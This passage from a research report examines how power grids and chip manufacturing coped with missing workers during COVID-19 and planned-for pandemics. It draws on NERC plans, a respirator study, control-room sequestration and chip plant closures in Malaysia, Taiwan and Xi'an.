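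E&E News' *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst* reports that in the spring of 2020 NERC called a pandemic a "people event". If too many operators and maintenance workers were missing, power companies might be unable to safely serve even their firm loads, the customers to whom they have promised an uninterrupted supply. NERC also expected problems with mutual assistance agreements, under which utilities lend each other repair crews after a disaster. These agreements work after a hurricane because crews elsewhere are unharmed, but in a pandemic neighboring utilities would be short of crews too.

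NERC's *Severe Impact Resilience* (2012), the follow-up to the workshop, considers a physical attack, a cyber attack and a solar storm, but not a pandemic. NERC thought the report's 33 recommendations might apply to other disasters. The report defines a "Severe Event" as an emergency so catastrophic that complete restoration is impossible. A "New Normal" follows, in which the grid runs for months or possibly years with less power and lower reliability. The task force also discussed what to do if a company lost both its main and backup control centers, and how to house employees and help their families.

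A pandemic could plausibly also lead to a long period of partial service, but the grid would be short of staff rather than equipment. In NERC's scenarios, equipment is wrecked and most of the staff survive. Running the grid in NERC's New Normal also takes a good deal of work, because operators have to keep revising their plans and choosing which customers to serve. After a pandemic, there might be too few operators left to do this, even with the equipment intact.

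### Respirators for an extreme pandemic

*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, a 2025 study by Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, examined whether the United States could protect the workers who keep food, water and their supporting industries going. The study came from the Oxford Biosecurity Group and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on feeding people after global catastrophes. It considered a much worse case, a disease so contagious that disposable masks would not protect people who work indoors with others. Those workers would need reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters, or powered ones in which a fan supplies filtered air.

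The study covers only the first three months because the researchers assumed that factories could increase respirator production after that. Most of the quantities are uncertain, so the researchers gave each one a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. A Monte Carlo simulation drew a random value from each range, calculated the result, and repeated this many times.

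| Quantity | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vital workers | 27 million | 14–48 million |
| Respirators they need | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| Respirators in hospital, military and national stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| Respirators quickly available from all sources | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |
| Respirators for the workers who keep respirator production going | 0.27 million | 0.11–0.66 million |

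Supply covers about a fifth of the need. Even the top of the supply range, 12 million, is below the bottom of the demand range, so there would be a shortage anywhere within the two ranges. The supply figure is uncertain because about 4.8 million of the 7.1 million are rubber respirators in private workplaces, a number Mulhall and colleagues inferred from a survey of employers and a guess that each user has between one and four. Someone would also have to find these respirators and get them to the people who need them. The researchers expect most other countries to be short as well, since China and the United States make most of the world's supply.

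Even if there are too few respirators for all vital workers, there may be enough for control rooms. National stockpiles hold an estimated 440,000 suitable respirators, several times what the electricity industry's 50,000 Tier 1 workers would need. The full 7.1 million respirators could equip the study's minimum energy and telecommunications workforce, about 2.3 million people, three times over. But the study's minimum workforce also includes 5.7 million food and farm workers and 3.3 million healthcare workers, and few governments would equip telephone technicians before nurses. Respirators worn at work also wouldn't stop workers from catching the disease at home.

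### How small a workforce would be enough

The estimate of 27 million vital workers falls within a wide range. American authorities classed about 55 million workers as essential during COVID-19. Mulhall and colleagues put the number that society would need in an extreme pandemic at between 25% of them (14 million) and 82% (45 million).

For the low figure, they imagined a country that had closed its restaurants and shops, delivered food to homes and postponed all healthcare that could wait. They assumed that businesses would use much less energy and telecommunications, so half of the essential workers in each sector would be enough, or 0.66 million in energy and 1.6 million in telecommunications. In critical manufacturing, they kept only 10% of workers outside respirator production.

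No engineering calculation supports the choice of half. Control rooms would need as many operators as before. But many people in the energy workforce do work that could stop for three months without much effect, so half the workforce could be more than enough for that long but too few for three years.

Mulhall and colleagues made an even smaller estimate, which has the same problem. They calculated that making and delivering respirators, including the necessary telecommunications, uses about half a percent of the country's energy. They assumed that 1% to 10% of energy workers could supply it, with the upper end set high to allow for the way networks behave. But a grid cannot easily shrink to serve a few factories. Someone would have to disconnect almost every other customer, choose a handful of power plants to run, and keep that small system in balance.

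These figures were also meant to show how many people need protection, not how many deaths a country could withstand. The low case assumes that half of the essential energy workers stay home, where a company that ran short could still call them in. If those workers were dead, the company would have no such reserve, so the assumption is not evidence that a grid would survive the death of half its staff.

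None of these studies was about keeping chip factories or AI data centers running. The council was rationing vaccine, NERC was concerned with the grid, and Mulhall and colleagues wanted people to have food and water. They accepted that suppliers further up the chain might have to wait until after the first three months. Chip production would be a natural thing to give up, since the chips already in use would last for years. A government that followed such a plan might keep the power on but let its chip factories stand idle, even if enough engineers were alive to run them.

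### What was expected to fail first

Mulhall and colleagues looked for weak points by reviewing published work and industry documents and interviewing eight people. Four had managed operations in vital industries, three were academics and one worked for a nongovernmental organization. In the energy industry, the researchers were most concerned about control-room operators and technicians. One infection can send a whole shift into quarantine, so a company without a plan could run out of these workers within a few weeks. They were also concerned about nuclear refueling, as the industry had been in 2007. They noted that telecommunications companies with backup generators but no priority fuel contract might be unable to buy fuel after a catastrophe.

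Fear could keep workers home even where the disease had barely spread. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, rice yields in Liberia fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts. Mulhall and colleagues attribute this largely to fear of infection, since far fewer people caught Ebola than later caught COVID-19. Rice farming in Liberia is very different from running an American substation, but the case suggests that counting only the sick could badly underestimate workforce loss when a disease is very deadly.

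The researchers warn that a collapse of the energy supply would cause every other vital industry to collapse too. Besides the usual chain of missing inputs, they describe a feedback loop between utility failures and infection. Households without water or electricity find it harder to wash and stay indoors, so more people become infected and miss work, which makes further utility failures more likely. As partial evidence, they cite an estimate that a ban on disconnecting utility customers could have reduced COVID-19 infections by 9% and deaths by 15%. Their simulation covers only respirators and leaves out this loop, so they cannot say what level of absence would start it.

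### Protecting the people who matter most

Mulhall and colleagues propose five measures for a country caught unprepared. They ranked the options in an internal workshop by criteria such as speed, cost and likely effectiveness, but did not test any of them.

The first measure is to collect respirators from businesses that can close and give them to vital workers. The second is for managers to keep crews apart, train workers to do each other's critical tasks, and clean the air with filters, fans or ultraviolet lamps. The researchers think a safe workplace would need at least ten times as much clean air per person as the best current standard provides. They also cite a finding that at the peak of an epidemic, a company can have up to twice as much labor available if it divides the work among existing staff instead of hiring, because new hires bring in infections.

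The third is sequestration, housing essential staff at their workplace so they are not infected elsewhere. During COVID-19, some workers at water plants, grid companies and factories that made materials for protective equipment lived on site for about a month. Sometimes a second team isolated at home before taking over. Mulhall and colleagues call for generous pay and strict standards, since migrant farm workers in crowded employer housing had more infections.

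Sequestration suits some jobs better than others. A grid operator could house 35 control-room staff in a few trailers, but nobody could do the same for 1.6 million telecommunications workers, many of whom have to travel to make repairs. Sequestration also has to start before anyone inside is infected. Where it worked, a control room could stay fully staffed even if a disease killed half the population, so losses in the most important jobs could be far below the death rate outside. Governments would depend on companies to arrange it, because private owners hold more than 85% of the country's critical infrastructure, according to GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2007). In April 2020, E&E News reported that the Department of Homeland Security had suggested utilities keep a "reserve force" in case they could not meet minimum staffing.

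The fourth measure addresses poverty among vital workers. Many farm and food workers have no paid sick leave and share transport to work, so they have reason to come in sick and are likely to infect one another. The researchers recommend safe travel and housing for vital workers, and a ban on utility disconnections.

The fifth is a plan for living without the infrastructure. Farmers and truck drivers could run engines on gas made from wood or go back to using animals, and officials could keep in touch by shortwave radio and satellite phone. Mulhall and colleagues cite an estimate that yields of major crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year without industrial agriculture, not counting any loss of labor. Under such a plan, the remaining fuel would go to growing and delivering food, trucking water and making protective equipment, and data centers would be a low priority.

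## Power grids during COVID-19

COVID-19 was the first test of the pandemic plans that power companies had been writing since the early 2000s, and the plans mostly worked. Chen and colleagues compared grids in the eastern United States, Australia, Europe, India and Brazil and reported that operators kept the power on throughout. Wormuth and colleagues reported no major disruptions in Canada. *Resilience of electric utilities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), an international study, also concluded that utilities had responded effectively. Freezing weather, not staff shortages, caused the rotating blackouts in Texas in February 2021.

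Published accounts describe the precautions in much more detail than the absences, so it is harder to say how large a workforce loss the grids withstood. The loss was probably small. In France, three employees at nuclear plants tested positive within days of the outbreak, and several of their contacts had to isolate for at least two weeks. According to the Daily Herald's *Get ready for more, longer blackouts*, a union official said in April 2020 that at least 10 American utility workers had died. Even a hundred times as many deaths would have been less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million staff that the electricity industry, excluding nuclear plants, had counted in 2007.

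### Living at the control center

New York's grid operator, NYISO, moved its control-room staff into trailers on March 23, 2020. Its *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes the arrangement. NYISO asked for volunteers and got 31 operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. Each had to test negative at a hospital before moving in. One group lived at the main control center and worked nights, and the other lived at the backup center and worked days, so an infection in one group could not reach the other. They stayed for eight weeks.

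Seven of the 31 operators were on duty at any one time, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. That averages 38 hours a week for each operator, an ordinary working week. New York therefore protected a full-sized team and did not test how small a team could run the grid.

Power Magazine's *NYISO Workers Now Living at Grid Control Centers* reports that two large utilities, Con Edison and National Grid, were also ready to take over if the control room lost its operators, and that they practiced this every year. To protect its own control rooms, National Grid likewise housed 200 workers at a secret location in March 2020, most of them in company recreational vehicles, and replaced them with another 200 at the end of the month. The backup utilities add a second pool of trained people, but they live in the same region, so an extreme pandemic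 would reach them at about the same time.

PJM sequestered a group of its dispatchers for 11 weeks in 2020 and did so again from December 2020 through March 2021. It housed the first group beside a third control room, converted from its training simulator, that could run the whole system if the other two failed. PJM had to arrange housing, meals, health care, exercise, laundry, virus tests and an epidemiologist to check the plans, according to IEEE-USA's *PES report ensuring service continuity during the pandemic*. Using the simulator as a control room made sense for a few months, but a grid operator that had permanently lost many dispatchers would need its simulator to train new ones.

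Smaller teams were easier to isolate. Slovenia's grid operator kept six people in its national control center for two weeks while their replacements waited in quarantine at home. The New York Power Authority (NYPA) isolated workers at several hydroelectric and fossil fuel plants in the spring. When infections rose again that winter, its transmission operators moved into their control center on December 27 "for a number of weeks", according to NYPA (2020).

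Many grid operators settled for keeping teams apart. The Texas operator alternated shifts between its main and backup control rooms. Western Australia's operator turned its backup room into a second full control room and had the day and night teams work in different buildings so that they never met. Staff at India's control centers opened spare rooms and handed over shifts remotely. In Brazil, operators received special training in coping with stress and absent colleagues.

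Chen and colleagues report that the Australian, Indian and Brazilian operators did not sequester anyone, and that their grids ran reliably too. So it isn't clear that sequestration was necessary against COVID-19, though it would matter more against a disease that spread faster or killed more of the people it infected.

NERC's *Pandemic Response* (2021), a list of lessons for power companies, reports that some companies also protected their control rooms by giving tasks that did not require a certified operator to staff working from home. This means fewer people have to be in the room, and in a severe staff shortage it would also save the certified operators' time. NERC also warned that the virus could contaminate a company's main and backup control centers at once, and advised companies to consider updating their plans for both.

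### Repairs with less help

Line crews could not work this way because they share trucks and, after a storm, often share trailers or hotel rooms with crews from other states. In April 2020 a council of industry leaders advised utilities not to send crews into areas with significant outbreaks, and many utilities limited or suspended mutual assistance. By the morning of April 13, storms had cut power to more than 1.3 million American customers. An executive at the industry's trade association was telling managers, "Plan as though you don't get outside help."

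Utilities relied heavily on that help after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which cut off more than 8.5 million customers. Even with the largest mutual assistance effort in the industry's history up to then, more than 800,000 of them still had no power over a week later. Repairs would have taken far longer with local crews alone. But the Daily Herald article predicted longer blackouts while crews were still dealing with the April storms, so it is not evidence that repairs actually slowed. Mutual assistance also did not stop everywhere. Robb (2020), NERC's chief executive, testified that July that more than half of the companies that answered a NERC questionnaire in March would support requests for help.

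Utilities also postponed maintenance, partly to keep outside workers away from their staff. The Intermountain power plant in Utah, a major source of electricity for Los Angeles, had planned to shut down for several weeks that spring for an overhaul. The plant postponed the work for a year because it would have brought 200 outside workers to a site with 485 employees. The Los Angeles Times article *How power companies are keeping your lights on during the pandemic* quotes a spokesman as saying that the plant could run with a skeleton crew for an extended period, but it doesn't specify the size of the crew or the length of time.

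Southern California Edison postponed planned work that wasn't critical but continued work to prevent its lines from starting wildfires. European companies postponed or canceled planned shutdowns of power plants. India scheduled fewer shutdowns of transmission lines during its lockdown. National Grid's line crews, however, continued maintenance as usual, wearing masks and keeping their distance.

At least in PJM's region, much of the work was only delayed. PJM and the plant owners rescheduled shutdowns in the spring, and over the whole of 2020 the owners still completed a significant amount of the work by moving it to later in the year or splitting long shutdowns into shorter ones. Owners can catch up on a repair backlog this way when the missing crews return.

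Spare parts were a weaker point. Utilities in PJM's region had some spares but depended largely on prompt deliveries, and factories around the world had slowed production because they were short of staff and raw materials. PJM told utilities not to count on suppliers for immediate help, and its members moved large transformers and other spares to where they might need them. A stock of this kind can replace the first few parts that fail, but later repairs depend on the factories again.

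Wormuth and colleagues point out that the grid can run for a while, but not indefinitely, without the engineers and managers whom utilities sent home as nonessential, because these employees plan the maintenance, test the equipment and design the substations. Utilities usually hire senior engineers from one another, which doesn't work if all of them are short at once. They find many of their junior engineers through internships and college recruitment fairs, most of which were canceled in 2020. A year without recruits does little harm to a utility if its experienced staff are still alive.

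### Longer hours and refueling at nuclear plants

US rules limit how long nuclear plant staff can work, because tired people make mistakes. In late March 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, offered plants temporary exemptions if they accepted looser limits. According to EUCI's *NRC to grant waivers for work hour limits at nuclear units*, staff at exempted plants could work no more than 16 hours in 24 and 86 hours in seven days. They had to have at least 10 hours off between work periods and six days off in any 30, and could work 12-hour shifts for no more than 14 days in a row.

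Running a grid is a different job from running a reactor, but fatigue is a danger in both, so these limits help in estimating how far overtime could make up for missing staff. Someone on 12-hour shifts could work at most 24 of them in 30 days, an average of 67 hours a week. At that pace, 18 people could fill the seven seats in New York's control room, so the pool of 35 estimated earlier could lose almost half its members. The NRC's limits would allow the 84-hour weeks in the earlier example for only two weeks at a time.

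Seven nuclear plants had exemptions from work-hour limits by April 23, 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants* (2020). NRC's *Issuance of Multiple Exemptions in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (March 2021) covers four plants in New York, Maryland, Illinois and Texas. The number of exemptions is not a measure of how many workers were sick. According to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About COVID-19 Part 26 Work Hour Control Exemption*, a plant could qualify without a confirmed case if its own precautions had left it with fewer people to schedule.

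Refueling a nuclear plant takes visiting specialists 30 to 60 days, and the industry had worried about it since its 2007 survey. The pandemic arrived when 32 nuclear stations were planning to refuel in spring 2020, and 56 of the country's 58 sites had refueling and maintenance shutdowns scheduled during the year. On March 20, the industry's trade association asked the federal government to ensure that workers would have protective equipment and access to the plants.

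Specialists still came to U.S. nuclear plants during the pandemic. On April 22, 18.1 of the country's 98.1 gigawatts of nuclear capacity were offline, mostly for spring refueling and maintenance, Power Magazine reported. Plants chose backups for critical jobs in case workers fell ill, according to NEI's *What Refueling a Nuclear Reactor During COVID-19 Taught the Industry*. The NRC also prepared guidance on labor-intensive tasks that plants could temporarily skip, including many of the usual refueling inspections, Utility Dive reported. Skipping an inspection saves labor but leaves any fault it would have found in place.

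The NRC says its inspectors spent nearly 150,000 hours on routine inspections in 2020 and completed more than the required minimum, although the pandemic disrupted a few procedures. They were also reviewing deferred maintenance and the use of overtime, according to NRC (2021). The agency had warned that it would order a plant to shut down if the operator couldn't staff it properly. In an extreme pandemic, some reactors might therefore shut down while they still had enough people to run, unless the government decided that the country's need for power was more important.

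### Demand under lockdown

Lockdowns closed offices, shops and factories, and electricity use fell nearly everywhere. In the table, the European and PJM figures come from Wormuth and colleagues and the others from Chen and colleagues. The PJM figure compares actual use with a forecast of use without the pandemic, and the rest compare 2020 with 2019.

| Grid | Period in 2020 | Change in electricity use |
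|---|---|---|
| India | Start of the lockdown | −25% to −30% |
| Spain | April | −25% |
| Italy | April | −18% |
| Belgium | April | −16% |
| United Kingdom | April | −14% |
| Netherlands | April | −12% |
| Sweden | April | +2% |
| China | February | −13%, or −11% adjusted for weather |
| PJM | Second week of April | −8% to −9% at the daily peak |

How far electricity use fell depended mostly on how strict the restrictions were. Sweden, which had the lightest restrictions of the European countries in the table, used slightly more power than the year before. The drop was short in most places. China's use had recovered fully by April, and India's had nearly recovered by July.

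Lower demand saved fuel but gave grid operators more work. Long power lines that carry little current raise the voltage, which can damage equipment if nobody corrects it. Operators in the United States, Europe, Australia and Brazil had to lower the voltage by switching off lines, connecting equipment that reduces it, and telling power plants to help. One of New York's sequestered operators said they had never seen demand so low during the day.

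Grid operators also had to re-estimate how much power people would use. PJM would normally have expected demand of about 100,000 megawatts on Monday, March 16. It lowered its forecast to 94,500, and the actual figure was 95,500. Italy's grid operator forecast demand only slightly less accurately than usual that spring, but it had to change power plants' schedules much more often. The volume of these changes in March was 59% higher than a year earlier.

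India's prime minister asked people to turn off their lights for nine minutes at 9 p.m. on April 5 as a gesture of solidarity. Demand fell by 32 gigawatts and then came back. Automatic controls alone might not have been enough to handle the change, but grid operators had prepared by lining up hydroelectric and gas plants that could change output quickly, adjusting the controls on other plants, and switching lines to hold the voltage steady.

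An engineer quoted in EPRI Journal pointed out that demand fell in spring in the northern hemisphere and autumn in the southern, when peaks are normally low and grids are easier to manage. A bigger drop could have been dangerous in some places. About one Australian house in three has solar panels, which reduce the demand that the grid operator has to meet. Chen and colleagues say that a 25% fall in demand could have put the Australian grid at greater risk of becoming hard to control. Mass death could easily reduce demand by more than that, and the reduction would be permanent. The surviving operators would have to manage it with fewer colleagues and with forecasts based on the population before the deaths.

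### Why a deadlier pandemic would be different

COVID-19 killed mostly people past working age, so nearly all utility staff who missed work could return. It also reached different regions at different times. In April 2020, when lockdowns in much of Europe were strictest, Chinese industry was recovering and could make equipment for countries whose factories had slowed. A faster and deadlier disease might leave no region able to supply the others.

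Sequestered crews also depended on people outside. New York's volunteers ate frozen pot pies and macaroni and cheese for the first few days, until the caterers could get fresh food, and a facilities team restocked whatever ran out. The volunteers got virus tests within four days of the decision to sequester, although tests were scarce. Australian governments exempted critical workers from travel bans so specialists could reach the power plants. Without shops, hospitals and officials, these crews would have had to leave the control centers when their supplies ran out, even if the disease was still spreading.

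Workers might also have been less willing to spend eight weeks in a trailer if their families had faced a high risk of death. The New York staff were volunteers, and their families came to the gates on Thursdays. A company could house the families too, but it would then have several times as many people to feed and test.

The plans also relied on the internet. Ninety percent of PJM's employees worked remotely, as did 95% of those at Elia, Belgium's grid operator. This kept nearly all visitors out of the control rooms while planners and engineers kept working. If the telephone and internet companies had lost much of their own staff, these employees could have done very little without going into the office.

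In 2020 and 2021, grid operators had time to handle other emergencies, which they might not have had with fewer people. From late 2020, Brazil had its worst drought in a century and ran short of water for its dams. To bring more power into the driest region, the grid operator accepted a smaller safety margin on some transmission lines. It planned for the loss of any one component instead of any two, which increased transmission capacity by 30%. Engineers had to design about 40 new operating measures and protection schemes to do this safely, so it would not be an easy way for a short-staffed grid to get by with less equipment.

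A grid might run short of fuel before it ran short of control-room staff. Wormuth and colleagues note that pandemic planners usually concentrate on the staff who run the transmission system and give little attention to the fuel supply. In 2020 gas and oil companies expected no interruption, and lower demand made their job easier. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed many young adults, illness disrupted coal supplies, and anthracite coal shipments to New York City reportedly fell by about 17%.

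## Chip manufacturing and its workers in the shortage of 2020–2023

Power companies lost few workers to COVID-19, but some chip plants were missing a third or more of their workers for weeks, and a few closed completely. These plants provide some of the best available data on how missing staff affect chip production. The closures came during a worldwide chip shortage that mostly had other causes.

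### What caused the shortage

Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected sales to collapse and canceled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, which people were buying to work from home. Car sales recovered sooner than expected, but that capacity was already taken when carmakers renewed their orders. The industry had also invested little in the older manufacturing processes used for many car chips.

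In September 2021 the U.S. government asked companies about the chip shortage, and more than 150 responded, including nearly every major chip producer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* identifies a lack of fab capacity as the main bottleneck. Companies also cited materials, and assembly and test, as bottlenecks. Median demand for the hardest-to-get chips was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 shutdowns reduced supply further.

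The department did not estimate how much of the shortage came from missing workers, but some of its figures suggest the share was small. Fabs ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, well above their usual level. They could hardly have done so with much of their staff absent.

Labor mattered more in chip assembly and test, especially in Malaysia, which does 13% of this work worldwide. Even if every Malaysian plant had lost 40% of its output for three months, the world would have lost only about 1.3% of a year's assembly and test output.

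Such an average understates the harm to particular customers, because a carmaker can't finish a car that is missing even one chip. Buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The department warned that closing a chip plant overseas for two or three weeks could therefore stop an American factory.

The plants also had little spare capacity to catch up. A storm in February 2021 stopped the Austin, Texas, fab of the German chipmaker Infineon, which did not expect output to recover until June (Infineon, 2021). The company could not make up the lost production because the fab was already running at full capacity.

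### Malaysia in the summer of 2021

Malaysia began a two-week lockdown on June 1, 2021. After lobbying by the chip industry's trade association, it let electronics factories operate with 60% of their workforce. The other 40% stayed home, the same share that American planners had assumed in 2007 would be absent, although most of these workers were healthy.

The worst documented outbreak at a chip plant was in Muar, where the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics employs about 4,200 people in assembly and test. At least 20 of them died, according to an investigation in the Taipei Times (2021). That is one worker in 210, compared with one Malaysian in 1,100. *ST Microelectronics Malaysia* (2021), a statement by the union federation IndustriALL, reported on August 17 that around 600 workers, or 14% of the staff, were in quarantine and more than 100 were still infected.

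One of the dead, a chief technician with more than two decades at the plant, had been working overtime in blocks of four 12-hour days, with two days off before a block of night shifts. That schedule averages 56 hours a week. If 60% of a workforce increased its hours from 40 a week to 56, it would supply 84% of the normal total. But those workers would also spend more time in a building where a disease is spreading.

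At first STMicroelectronics closed only the areas where it had found infections. The government then ordered the whole plant to close from July 29 to August 4. Some production lines had to close again until August 21, according to Metal News' *The closure of the runaway chip factory in Malaysia has spread to* (2021), which cites an executive at the car parts maker Bosch. STMicroelectronics' *Q3 2021 Financial Results* (2021) reports that the disruption cost the company about $100 million more in revenue than it first expected, mainly in car chips. The extra loss was about 3% of the quarter's revenue. The plant was back at full production before the quarter ended.

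Malaysia's health ministry ordered Infineon's assembly and test plant in Melaka, which had 8,000 employees, to stop work on June 2, 2021, and let the company back into all eight production blocks by June 8. But quarantine, testing and disinfection left very few people available, so Infineon told customers to expect to lose two to three weeks of production in total, SemiMedia reported. After a second closure at the end of the month, the plant had lost 20 days in June, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Germany’s Infineon says chip stocks at a ‘historic low’ amid factory shutdowns* (2021). The article gives the shortfall as 400 million to 500 million, presumably chips, since the loss in euros was much smaller.

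In Infineon's *Q3 2021 Earnings Call Transcript* (2021), managers put the lost revenue at a "high double-digit million euro amount" for the quarter to June and forecast a further loss of about €100 million for the next quarter. Together, these losses equal about 3% of the company's revenue for the two quarters. The managers did not expect full output until late August, so 20 days without production would mean almost three months of reduced output.

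Meanwhile, unfinished chips piled up at Infineon because its assembly and test plants could not keep up with its fabs. The company could finish these chips later, so the closure was less costly than losing the same number of days in a fab.

Three of the 3,500 employees at Unisem, a Malaysian assembly and test company, died, a rate close to the national death rate. The company later closed for a week and expected to lose about 2% of its annual production, according to The Edge Singapore. A week is about 2% of a year, so the company did not expect to make up the loss through overtime.

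### From Malaysian chips to unfinished cars

The closures affected carmakers within weeks. In August 2021 Toyota said it would cut global production by 40% and suspend nearly all its lines across 14 Japanese plants, blaming a shortage of parts caused by COVID-19 in Southeast Asia. Ford suspended work at an American plant because it lacked a chip-related part from Malaysia, according to fDi Intelligence. The Bosch executive expected his supply of chips for several vehicle control units to run out that month.

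Toyota's cuts came partly from missing chips and partly from an outbreak at a factory that makes wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a car's electrical parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a single COVID case rocked the world's biggest carmaker* (2021). Malaysia's chipmakers were essentially back to normal by late August, but Toyota did not expect to begin recovering its lost production until October.

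During the shortage, losses grew along the supply chain much as they do in the input-output models. A chip plant that loses a few percent of its annual output can stop a car factory that has only a few days' stock of the chip it needs. Data centers are less exposed because they need new chips only to replace broken servers or to expand.

### A quarantine in Taiwan

King Yuan Electronics, which tests and packages chips for other companies, had an outbreak among its migrant workers in June 2021. It stopped its two Taiwanese factories for 48 hours to disinfect them and expected to lose 4% to 6% of the month's output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Chip Packaging Hub Halts Production After COVID-19 Outbreak*. About 2,100 migrant workers then had to stay away for 14 days. By June 6 the company had screened its 7,106 employees and found 195 infections, according to Taiwan News.

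The company moved local employees to the vacant jobs and kept the factories open, but it raised its forecast loss to between 30% and 35% of June's output, according to Taipei Times (2021). Losing 30% of the staff for 14 days removes about 14% of a month's labor, so even with the two-day shutdown, a proportional loss would have been only about 20%.

The migrant workers were probably concentrated on the production floor, so their absence removed a larger share of the machine operators than of the company's whole staff. Their replacements also had to do unfamiliar work. King Yuan's forecast may have been too pessimistic, since the company made it early in the quarantine. According to Fortune (2021), the company planned to catch up once the workers returned and expected no major effect on the full year.

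### Two companies in the Xi'an lockdown

Xi'an, a Chinese city of 13 million, went into lockdown on December 23, 2021. It has two Samsung fabs that make NAND flash, the memory chips in phones and solid-state drives, and a Micron plant that assembles and tests DRAM, the working memory of computers.

Samsung's two fabs in Xi'an employed over 3,300 people and produced 15.3% of the world's NAND flash, according to TechSpot's *Samsung and Micron chip manufacturing plants impacted by lockdowns in China*. On December 29, 2021, during the city's lockdown, Samsung announced that it was adjusting production but did not say by how much (Asia Business Daily, *Prolonged Lockdown in Xi'an... Will Memory Chip Prices Rebound Sooner?*). The main difficulty was scheduling shifts with limited staff, according to Yeh (2021), *Xi’an Lockdown Update, Samsung to Adjust NAND Flash Production Manpower and Capacity*.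 Yeh's employer, the market research firm TrendForce (2021), reported that water and power seemed sufficient and that the fabs had enough materials for several months.

Kim, a journalist at the Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that the fabs kept running throughout the lockdown and returned to normal operation on January 26. TrendForce's *Price Drop of NAND Flash Products for 1Q22 Expected to Taper to* (2022), published two days earlier, concluded that the lockdown had delayed deliveries but caused no "tangible loss" of memory production.

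That conclusion may have been premature. Samsung had reduced the number of new wafers it fed into the fabs, according to 思坦 in *Chinese city Xi'an's pandemic lockdown raises concern for DRAM and NAND memory*. A wafer takes around three months to pass through a fab, so starting fewer wafers in January would have reduced the output of finished chips in about April. The fabs could look almost unaffected in January because they were finishing wafers started the previous autumn.

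Micron lost more staff, or at least disclosed more about it. 思坦 reported that the number of workers on Micron's packaging and test lines had fallen to 50% of normal. In a statement reprinted by StorageNewsletter as *Micron Statement on Current Situation on Covid in Xi'an, China*, the company acknowledged some effect on output and said that other suppliers would help. In its *Fiscal Q2 2022 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022), Micron again described a loss of output at Xi'an but said it had met its commitments to customers by using its other factories.

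### Whether fabs need fewer people

The table compares the plants with the clearest records.

| Plant | Work | Staff missing | Duration | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | Fab | Not disclosed | About a month | No tangible loss by late January |
| Micron, Xi'an | Assembly and test | 50% on packaging and test lines | About a month | Some loss, covered by other plants |
| King Yuan, Taiwan | Assembly and test | 30% | Two weeks | 30–35% of a month's output (forecast) |
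| Infineon, Melaka | Assembly and test | Nearly all during closures | 20 days in June | Reduced output for almost three months |
| STMicroelectronics, Muar | Assembly and test | 14% in quarantine in mid-August; nearly all during the closure | One week fully closed, other weeks partly | Over $100 million in revenue |
| Unisem, Malaysia | Assembly and test | Nearly all | One week | 2% of a year's output (forecast) |

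Fabs appear to have lost less, and another comparison within one company supports this. Infineon also has a fab in Kulim, Malaysia, where infections and quarantine reduced production capacity in June 2021. The fab did not close, and when Infineon's managers explained the quarter's results to investors, they listed Melaka and the Austin storm as disruptions but not Kulim.

Neither comparison shows how much output a fab loses for a given level of absence. Samsung did not disclose how many workers were missing, and Infineon said in its notice only that "many people" were absent at Kulim. Samsung might have lost little output because few workers were absent.

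Government decisions also explain part of the difference. The authorities in Xi'an let Samsung keep operating, while Malaysian officials closed the plants in Muar and Melaka and sent home people who were well enough to work. The Malaysian closures therefore provide little evidence of how few workers could have kept those plants running. King Yuan provides better evidence because it stayed open with part of its workforce.

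Automation is probably the main technical reason fabs would cope better with missing workers than assembly and test plants. In a modern fab, machines carry wafers between tools, so wafers don't pile up waiting for an absent worker to move them. Assembly and test plants, especially older ones, rely more on people to load machines and handle parts. The Melaka plant employed more than twice as many people as Samsung's two fabs in Xi'an, although their products differ so much that this is only a rough comparison.

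Clean rooms may also have slowed infection in fabs, since the air is filtered and workers cover their hair and faces to protect the wafers. But fab workers still eat and change clothes together, and often ride the same buses. Much of assembly and test also takes place in clean rooms, though less strict ones, so the fabs' advantage was probably small.

A fab's smaller staff is also more specialized. An assembly plant can reassign office workers to load machines, as King Yuan did with some of its local employees, but few people in any company could replace an engineer who knows why a particular etching tool drifts. Fabs could therefore do better than assembly plants if a random 30% of workers stayed home for two weeks, but worse if those workers never came back.

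### Living at the factory

During Shanghai's lockdown of about two months in the spring of 2022, chip factories could stay open if they used a closed loop, the Chinese version of sequestration, in which workers lived on site or moved only between dormitory and plant. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, kept its Shanghai fabs running this way. Its revenue rose slightly from the first quarter to the second, but that includes revenue from fabs in other Chinese cities, so it is weak evidence of how much the Shanghai fabs produced.

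A closed loop at a chip factory has to be far larger than the one at New York's grid control centers, where 37 people lived in trailers. Housing the entire staff of Samsung's Xi'an fabs would mean feeding and testing about 90 times as many people. A factory could house only some of its workers and run longer shifts, but it would still need deliveries of food, gases and chemicals. The Xi'an fabs had enough materials in stock for several months, so food would probably have run out first.

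A company also cannot easily replace workers who fall ill inside the loop while the city is locked down. Shanghai's government had the staff to test workers, control movement and deliver supplies. A government that had lost much of its staff might not be able to support dozens of factories this way.

### Engineers and machines that could not travel

A fab also depends on field engineers from equipment makers such as ASML to install its machines and repair faults that its own staff cannot fix. Travel bans and quarantine rules made visits harder during the pandemic, so equipment makers relied more on remote support and on engineers already in the fab's country. Some chip plants have such engineers on site all the time, and Unisem included resident engineers and contractors when it vaccinated its staff.

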